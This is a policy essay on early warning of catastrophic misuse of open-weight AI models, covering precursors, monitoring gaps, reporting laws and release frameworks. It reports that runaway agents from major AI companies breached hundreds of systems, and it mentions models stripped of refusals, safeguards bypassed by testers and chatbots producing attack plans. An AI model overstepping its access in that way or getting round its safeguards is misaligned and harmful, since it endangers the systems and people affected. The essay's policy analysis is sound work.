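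No known smaller attack preceded the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was an American army scientist, who died before any trial. The sender already had the skill and materials, so there were none of the usual signs of a group acquiring them. Hundreds of anthrax hoaxes had occurred in the United States in the late 1990s, but a hoax involves few of the same steps as a real attack, and the many false alarms may have made a real attack harder to recognise.

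The first anthrax letters of 2001 were postmarked 18 September. They caused skin infections in New York that doctors did not identify as anthrax until October. On 4 October, officials announced a case in Florida and suggested that it might be natural. A second batch of letters was postmarked 9 October, and four of the five deaths came after it. The first batch was therefore a precursor of the second, but only five days passed between the first diagnosis and the second postmark.

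The cyberattacks of 2017 are a better precedent for open-weight models because they began with the release of files that nobody could take back. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, including a powerful exploit for Windows that Microsoft had fixed on 14 March. By late April, researchers scanning the internet had found tens of thousands of computers infected with a related tool from the leak. By early May, criminals were using the exploit to mine cryptocurrency, a small harm that relied on the same exploit as the larger attacks that followed.

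WannaCry, ransomware that spread using this exploit, struck on 12 May, 59 days after the fix and 28 days after the leak. Many people had recognised the danger, and the body responsible for the English health service's computer systems had sent hospitals alerts in March and April, but about a third of hospital trusts in England were still disrupted. Although this precursor had been front-page news around the world, NotPetya struck 46 days after WannaCry, using the same exploit among other methods, and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion.

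The most informative precursors in these cases were also among the latest. Aum's early failures came years before the Tokyo attack but gave only a vague indication of it. The sarin attack in Matsumoto was a much more direct warning, but it came only nine months before Tokyo. The first anthrax letters gave only days of warning. In 2017 there was a clear technical warning and an available fix, but much of the harm still occurred because organisations did not install it.

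Studying only cases that ended in catastrophe gives some evidence of how often catastrophes have precursors, but none of how often smaller harms occur without a catastrophe following. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food with salmonella, as a trial run for disrupting a local election. No larger attack followed, so the outbreak would have been a poor predictor of one. It was also hard to recognise as an attack, and investigators took about a year to establish that it was deliberate.

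### What happened with sexual imagery

Sexual imagery made with open image models is the best available test of these ideas, because it has already caused harm on a large scale and several organisations have counted the cases. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) explains that offenders who make child abuse images prefer such models because the models run offline on the user's own device, with few opportunities for moderation. Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open image model, came out in August 2022.

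AI images spread quickly on offenders' forums. In June 2023, researchers from Stanford University and the child-safety organisation Thorn reported that AI images made up less than 1% of the child abuse files in one community of offenders, but had been increasing since August 2022. That October, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, reported 20,254 AI images on a single forum in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal.

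Downloadable variants of image models appeared at about the same time. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 that could make images of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Reports that the IWF acted on rose later, from 51 in 2023 to 245 in 2024. The rise in videos came last. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, cite an IWF figure of a 26,385% increase in AI-generated child abuse videos between 2024 and 2025. The IWF had found only 13 in 2024, so the increase implies about 3,443 in 2025.

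| Signal | When it began to move | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI images on offenders' forums | From August 2022 | June 2023 |
| Downloadable variants | From November 2022 | 2025 |
| Reports of AI images to the IWF | 2023 to 2024 | Spring 2025 for the 2024 total |
| AI videos found by the IWF | 2024 to 2025 | July 2025 for the first half of the year |

Forum activity rose first, then reports, then video, as the idea of early warning would suggest. But the images on the forums were already illegal and harmful, so the forum activity was an early stage of the harm rather than a sign that preceded it. It still warned that the harm would grow. Anyone who read the IWF's report in October 2023 had more than a year before the surge in video, enough time for hosting sites and lawmakers to act.

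The number of variants would also have been a useful signal if anyone had published it in 2023. The site where most of them appeared displayed download numbers all along, but the main study came out after reports had multiplied. The variant and IWF counts also measure different things, since most of the variants imitated adult women, usually celebrities, while the IWF counts images of children. The order in which the two counts grew is suggestive, but it doesn't show that growth in one predicted growth in the other.

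Report totals can also mislead. The main American reporting centre for child abuse material received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, compared with 67,000 in 2024. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had filed the great majority of the 2025 reports after finding known abuse images in data collected for training AI, so those reports were not about new images that offenders had made with AI.

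Mai and colleagues explain that the signals are still hard to use. Download counts, declared links between models, and example images are often self-reported and easy to falsify. They disappear when models move to file-sharing sites and private channels, and people who share an image rarely disclose which model made it. Mai and colleagues say it is still an open problem which of these signals predict malicious use. Four years of outcome data have not settled this for sexual imagery, so a quick answer is unlikely for biological weapons, where there are no outcomes to compare the signals with.

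### Cheap, repeated harm and rare mass harm

Sexual imagery gave warning partly because people can make it cheaply and repeatedly. Mai and colleagues cite a report that websites for "nudifying" pictures of real people receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. A user needs only a photograph, sees immediately whether the model worked, and can try again if the image is poor. The harm grows with the number of users, and some of the images reach victims, charities and the police. Propaganda can also be made cheaply and repeatedly. CSIS says that generative AI has dramatically reduced the cost of producing persuasive content.

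A mass-casualty attack differs on nearly all of these points. Only one person or group has to succeed, and failed attempts use up time and money and may lead to arrest. The attack also requires physical work that a better model cannot do, and outsiders may see no sign of the preparation.

Changes in risk are much easier to detect from incident counts when the harm is common than when it is rare. If the number of abusive images doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, any competent monitor will notice. Suppose instead that the expected number of mass-casualty attacks with open-weight models rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 a year. The probability of seeing none in the next year falls only from 95% to e^(−0.5), or 61%, so a year without an attack is still the most likely outcome.

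The sexual-imagery record shows that people adopt an open model for a forbidden purpose within months when the model can do most of the task, and that refusals and filtering do little to stop them once they have the weights. It provides little evidence about catastrophic misuse that also requires laboratory skill or dangerous materials. Cyber misuse falls between these two cases. Attempts take few resources and are easy to repeat, so many minor intrusions will probably precede a very large one. But WannaCry and NotPetya spread across the world within days of their release, and a rising count of ordinary intrusions would not have revealed when that would happen.

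### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an event. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI enables. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), a *Harvard Gazette* interview about the paper, Stephen Casper defined a major event by the same thresholds of harm that define catastrophic scale.

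Casper told Pazzanese that two features of such an event can be predicted, including its general type, since AI companies and government institutes are mainly concerned about biological, chemical and cyber risks. Monitors can use these categories to decide where to look, but institutions' concerns are weak evidence of what attackers will do. Breaking Defense argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as similarly important. The severity figures support that advice, since about one in ten conventional attacks that kill at least 10 people kills at least 50. A bombing planned with a chatbot could reach the Belfer threshold before any cyber, biological or chemical attack does, and it would not count against predictions that cover only those three types.

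Casper also predicts that the event will probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. The type of model affects how much warning there is, because a company might have seen an attacker's earlier attempts with its closed model, while attempts with a private copy of an open-weight model might never have been noticed.

This prediction, however, rules out very little. It would be wrong only if the catastrophe involved a closed model with good safeguards, and afterwards most people would say that the safeguards had been poor. To make the prediction testable, forecasters would have to define adequate safeguards beforehand, for example by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in a named test. It would be more useful to predict the order of events. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the first major attack will follow a publicly known failed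 attempt by the same group or with the same method.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public that covered both a smaller AI harm event and a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. Even accurate answers about both would not establish which was likely to come first, because the smaller event could be very likely and still happen too late to warn of the larger one.

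### Whether early shocks are useful

Some people who fear extreme risks from AI see an advantage in the steady release of open-weight models. They argue that many different people will misuse each new model, so the world will discover its dangers while they are still limited. Models kept inside companies can become far more capable before anyone outside learns what they can do. Early shocks would then lead governments to restrict releases before open-weight models could cause irreversible harm. People can hold this view without wanting anyone to cause harm, and they may prefer that responsible testers demonstrate the danger first.

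Recent events give the argument some support. Pazzanese reports that runaway agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, and Casper said that such events had done much to provoke a reckoning among the public and policymakers. But the agents came from closed companies, so the breaches are evidence that visible incidents get attention, but not that open release is needed to produce such incidents.

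Misuse of open-weight models may be too well hidden to have the same effect. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites interviews in which former members of Boko Haram said that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and outsiders had little idea of it at the time. No one can learn from a shock until it becomes public and investigators trace it to a model.

The argument also needs the first shock to be small. If severity is heavy-tailed, it usually would be, but this isn't guaranteed, and for a contagious disease the gap between a failed attack and an uncontrollable one could be narrow. After the shock, everyone would still have the model that caused it. The view is therefore most plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can patch software after a minor incident, and least plausible for biology, where protecting people takes much longer. Its supporters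 also concede that open-weight models may trail closed ones by too much to give useful warning of what the best models can do.

A major AI-enabled attack would not necessarily lead to good policy either. Breaking Defense warns that it could bring unpredictable, heavy-handed rules, such as compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models, and that these might slow American developers and benefit China. Whether or not that is right about China, rules written in the weeks after an attack would probably target the method just used, and the next attacker could use a different one.

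Governments can get some of the same information without victims. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The same test on models with their refusals removed would show how much help a private copy gives, though it would not show whether anyone could carry out the plans.

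*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. In one terrorism scenario reproduced in the paper, a radioactive car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and direction specified. Insurers must estimate their losses even though no such attack has ever happened there. For AI, the paper proposes that one team write the scenarios and another estimate their probability and cost, so that the people who imagine a disaster do not also decide how likely it is. A scenario this detailed would also list the steps an attacker must complete, and so show which failed attempts should count as precursors.

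## Who watches for these signals, and what would make them act

Every signal described so far depends on someone collecting it, usually for another purpose. Security companies investigate malware to protect their customers, hosting sites count downloads to show which models are popular, and government institutes test models to advise ministers. Each sees part of what a catastrophe would require, but nobody is responsible for combining what they see. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, found the same gap when they studied how outsiders might detect AI systems that had escaped human control. The useful evidence was in network traffic, billing records and public sources, and no institution combined it.

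### What each watcher can see

| Watcher | What it publishes, and how often | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Tests of selected models, at irregular intervals | Who uses a model, and for what |
| Threat-intelligence teams | Reports on malware and intrusions, several times a year | Attackers who run models privately |
| Hosting sites | Download counts, updated continuously; few explanations of removals | Anything that happens after a download |
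| AI developers | Test results at release; occasional reports on misuse of their own services | Use of downloaded weights |
| Counter-terrorism groups | Case totals and individual posts, at irregular intervals | People who plan in silence |
| Incident databases | New entries, continuously | Events that journalists miss |
| DNA-synthesis companies | No regular public figures | Orders placed with other companies |

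Government evaluators run the most careful tests, but their results can take weeks or months to appear. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and published its findings nine days later. 日本時事新聞 reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute published its GLM-5.3 results on 30 October, which was 63 days after the weights came out. UK AISI did not publish its internal measurements of the capability gap until July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI were faster with Kimi K3, publishing a joint assessment a week after Moonshot announced the model on 16 July.

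Threat-intelligence teams see real attacks, but their reports often don't identify the model used. In August, for example, Axios reported that researchers at a company called Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. An agent's software can be open source while its model is closed, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight model.

Hosting sites have the fastest data. Soon after GLM-5.3's release, Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three further-trained ones. But outsiders can manipulate such figures, so an alarm that relied on downloads alone would be easy to set off deliberately. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described a repository that posed as an OpenAI privacy tool and stole data from people who ran it. It recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours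 and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Investigators suspected that someone had inflated the numbers to make it look trustworthy.

Developers of closed models can study misuse of their own services, but developers that publish weights know little more than the public about how those weights are used afterwards. Counter-terrorism groups instead monitor people who might misuse the models. An NPR story published by WNYC reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a chat room supporting Islamic State who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. This is evidence of interest, and possibly of intent, but a single claim can't show whether such use is becoming more common.

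Incident databases mostly repeat what journalists have already found. For example, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is an AI-written summary of press coverage. That coverage was about tests by the research group AI Forensics, which found that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude images. A database built this way can show what the press covers, but it will miss a failed attack that only the police know about.

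DNA-synthesis companies are the only watchers in the table that might see someone trying to buy biological materials. Many check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is, so a suspicious order could give warning before any harm occurs. However, most researchers who order material from a dangerous organism have a legitimate reason, and the company cannot tell from the order whether AI helped design it. Without regular figures on flagged and refused orders, outsiders cannot tell whether suspicious requests are becoming more frequent.

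### The missing measurements

Several of the most informative signals have no known regular public series, although someone already holds much of the data.

| Missing series | Who could produce it |
|---|---|
| Days from a model's release to the first working copy without refusals | Hosting sites, with independent testers |
| Language models found running on stolen computing power | Cloud companies |
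| Share of banned users who try to return | Developers of closed models |
| Model used in each AI-assisted plot, and where it ran | Police |
| DNA orders flagged or refused each month | DNA-synthesis companies |
| Novices' success in the laboratory with each generation of open-weight models | Government institutes |

The holders of this data have reasons to keep it private. A cloud company may not want to reveal that thieves use its machines, and the police may want to protect a trial. Publishing only totals, a few months late, would avoid many of these problems and still be much better than publishing nothing. Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal data-sharing between infrastructure companies and independent monitors, with funding from outside the AI industry. They think it would be especially useful to monitor network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models,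 but warn that outsiders see less as systems move from the cloud to local machines. An attacker with a private copy of an open-weight model could be among the hardest to observe.

### Why the reporting laws fit badly

Some laws require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

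The operator of a closed model can find misuse in its own records. When someone uses a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer can report an attack only if the victim notices it, investigators identify the model, and somebody tells the developer. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 20% and 50%, the developer would learn of only 8% of attacks, and a shorter reporting deadline would not help it report the rest.

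SB 53's definition of an incident is also written for developers that control their models. One category covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that leads to death or injury. This suits a company that guards its weights better than one that publishes them, because little of what people do with published weights is unauthorised. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialised, which is too late for a warning. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. This may be more useful for open weights, because a security company or a victim can know about an attack that the developer doesn't.

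Some of the models that matter most may not be covered at all. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where the active parameters are those a model uses for each token. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, so it would have needed more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Developers typically train on tens of trillions, so GLM-5.3 probably falls well short. The threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, corresponds to about 42 trillion tokens, which is much closer to normal practice.

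European rules take more account of open release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code of practice acknowledges that open weights are hard to monitor, and therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on a model. Someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can also become its legal provider, but the European Commission's guidelines suggest that this should usually require a modification that uses at least a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who uploads a copy modified in this way would probably not have a provider's duties.

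Another problem is that Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and an American state may find it hard to enforce a reporting duty against a company in Beijing. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that China's rules for generative AI applied to open models but focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could carry a warning to the Chinese government, which has the most influence over Z.ai and Moonshot. It will help only if one side has noticed a warning sign and is willing to share it, and the public may never hear of the exchange.

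### Yellow lines and red lines

A signal leads to a decision only if it reaches someone with authority, that person has a standard for judging it, and there is still something useful to do. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network. But neither of the institutes that made the assessment had the power to stop the release, and Moonshot went ahead.

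In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, proposed a standard for such decisions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish red lines (unacceptable outcomes) from yellow lines (early warnings that should lead to stronger safety measures). A companion framework sets out the lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers. Developers should consider four dimensions when judging how much margin of safety an open release needs.

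| Dimension | What developers assess | Why open weights matter |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | One release reaches every kind of user at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards | Developers must consider what an attacker could add through further training |
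| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm | Defenders can use the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together outpace the fourth. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with good defences but not in one without them. Tse and colleagues also point out that attackers need not be skilled, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. Assessing each group separately would underestimate the danger.

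The result determines the release zone. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the model's safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, for instance by admitting only approved researchers or serving the model through an API while it considers publishing the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

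The weakness of this scheme is that it relies on the developer's own decision, which Tse and colleagues call a holistic judgement. Combining the dimensions is sensible because they affect one another, but an outsider cannot easily check the result, and the person making the judgement may be under pressure to release. The framework also bases the intensity of testing on how a model compares with closed models. A release that exceeds the best closed models warrants an outside audit and the most intensive testing, while one that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance.

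This lets the baseline rise as closed models improve. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but closed models had improved by then. Z.ai's model card lists GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Fable 5. As long as closed models stay ahead, open-weight models could become steadily more dangerous without ever qualifying for the strictest treatment. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, but set no schedule.

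After release, the framework relies on indirect monitoring. Developers can look at abuse of similar closed models, examine modified copies on public hosting sites, and share warnings. They can also put identifying marks in a model's weights or outputs to help trace models derived from it, although a skilled user can often remove them. Tse and colleagues accept that, even with these measures, developers would still not see all uses of an open model. Evidence of abuse on closed models is the easiest of these signals to get, but it may miss people who chose to run a model privately to avoid being watched.

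A developer that moves a published model into the red zone cannot recall the copies. Tse and colleagues say that the response must then shift to the rest of the ecosystem. Hosting sites could remove the model or check the identity of people who download it, and companies that serve it to customers could monitor its use. Other measures would focus on the likely targets. For instance, software companies could speed up fixes and DNA-synthesis companies could tighten their checks. The developer's main remaining decision is about its next model, so a red classification is far more useful before release than after.

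### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a capability signal changing an open-weight developer's plans. Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during training. When it announced the model on 14 August, it withheld the weights and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German AI site KIberblick.

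eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. Tse and colleagues later used the release as an example of structured access. Neither assessment is fully independent, since Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the framework together, but the precedent is real. A developer that competes partly on openness accepted a delay because of what its tests had shown.

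Withholding the weights of GLM-5.3 gave defenders little extra time. They already had 129 days' warning from Mythos Preview when Z.ai announced the model, and the delay extended that to 143 days, or by about 11%. Defenders could use the extra two weeks to look for flaws, and some of that work had begun by the day of the announcement, when Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. But two weeks is short even for installing fixes that already exist, as WannaCry showed.

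The delay did not produce lasting safeguards either. Z.ai had said it would use the delay to test and strengthen its protections, but a month after the release, Fasano and colleagues still got past them easily. They concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

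Tse and colleagues say Z.ai released the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations and preparations, but a model can complete an evaluation without passing it. If Z.ai had stated beforehand that it would extend the delay if simple attacks succeeded more than, for example, 10% of the time, outsiders could have judged whether the model was ready. A 10% limit might have been impossible to meet with current methods, and Z.ai would then have had to decide openly whether to release the weights anyway.

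Outside warnings had no visible effect on the release date. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but Z.ai had reason to discount a warning from a competitor. CAISI, Anthropic and the Japanese institute all published their assessments after the release, too late to affect the decision about this model, though they could still inform defenders and influence later models.

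### One removal on Hugging Face

Hugging Face responded to a different signal in early October, when it took down a copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. By November, Stokel-Walker had found another copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which the same uploader had made available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders that were marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed the first copy and left the other models up.

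The site's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not prove that the uploader had any of these aims, so the description on the page is important evidence. This could explain the takedown, but not why similar descriptions remained elsewhere. They may have stayed up partly because moderation relies heavily on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion. Even a highly capable model may escape attention if nobody reports it.

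The removal probably changed very little for a would-be attacker, who could download a similar copy from the same site. It may also have made a useful signal less reliable. If Hugging Face removes models that uploaders advertise for hacking and keeps equally capable ones with blander descriptions, uploaders will learn to write blander descriptions. Researchers' counts of models advertised for attacks would then fall, even though the same files were still available.

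Hugging Face has a much clearer test for files that endanger the people who download them. The Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face* guide says the site works with a security company that scans models for malicious code. The site also disabled the fake privacy tool that had been stealing data. Scanning a model for code that attacks the user's computer doesn't reveal what the user plans to do with the model.

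Even when one site removes models consistently, users can upload them to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still there over a week later. Civitai had acted under pressure from payment processors, which suggests that a hosting site may respond faster to a threat to its income than to published evidence of harm.

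A better rule would use a test result alongside the label. For example, hosting sites could require identity checks for any copy that no longer refuses harmful requests and scores above a stated level on an independent test of building exploits. Uploaders could not avoid this rule by changing a description. But someone would have to pay for the testing, and determined users could still share files elsewhere.

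### Thresholds and their costs

Agreeing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result after spending months and a great deal of money on a model. Some evidence suggests that developers act on such commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025. That year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help someone develop biological weapons.

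Their protections included deployment controls and real-time monitoring, which an open-weight developer cannot impose on people who download its model. The developer has to decide whether to publish, delay, restrict access or retrain while it still controls the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that open-weight models should meet a stricter threshold than closed ones with the same abilities.

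How strict it should be depends on what the response costs. Suppose that a response costs C and would prevent a fraction e of a catastrophe with losses H. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

p* = C / (e × H).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-week delay costs $3 million and prevents 4% of the $1 billion loss expected from a catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 7.5%. Withholding the model permanently costs $60 million and prevents only 20% of the loss, because many attackers could switch to another model, so it requires a probability above 30%. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible worlds, the common signal raised the probability to 9.5% and the rare signal raised it to 44%. The common signal would therefore justify only the delay, while the rare signal would justify either measure.

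False alarms would still be frequent. In that example, a developer who delayed whenever the common signal appeared would do so in 380 safe worlds and 40 dangerous ones. This may be tolerable for a two-week delay, but permanent restrictions with the same rate of false alarms would needlessly deprive many people of useful models.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how such a restriction could hurt defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company investigated the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the safeguards on American models had obstructed the defence. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking. A rule that blocked GLM-5.2 because of its test scores would have taken it away from the defenders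 too. Closed-model companies could reduce this harm by giving trusted security teams access before an emergency, but those teams would still depend on the companies' approval.

Openness has wider benefits that are harder to measure. Researchers can inspect the model, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight AI. The benefits are probably substantial, though nobody can yet compare them precisely with a small chance of catastrophe.

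Watching everyone who downloads a model would also affect mostly innocent people. Suppose a popular model has 400,000 lawful users and four who are planning attacks. An identity check that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful users would put 4,000 innocent people under suspicion. The fourth attacker could get a copy from someone else. Checks on downloads therefore make more sense for a few exceptionally capable models than for every model on a hosting site.

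Fixed thresholds can also go out of date. A rule written a few years ago might have treated beating experts on a biology test as a red line, but all 13 open models in Reflection's comparison now do that. Voluntary thresholds are also weak because an attacker can use a model from the most permissive developer. Özcan and colleagues note that when one company considers a model too dangerous to release openly, another can publish a similar one after minimal evaluation.

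The most workable arrangement would probably be for fixed thresholds to trigger a review and for people to decide its outcome. For example, a high score on an agreed exploit test could automatically delay the release of the weights for a month and bring in outside testers, who would publish their findings before the developer decided whether to release the model. Withholding the weights permanently would require stronger evidence, such as repeated success against a defended network or a large laboratory trial showing that the model helped novices. The developer would have to publish these conditions before training the model.
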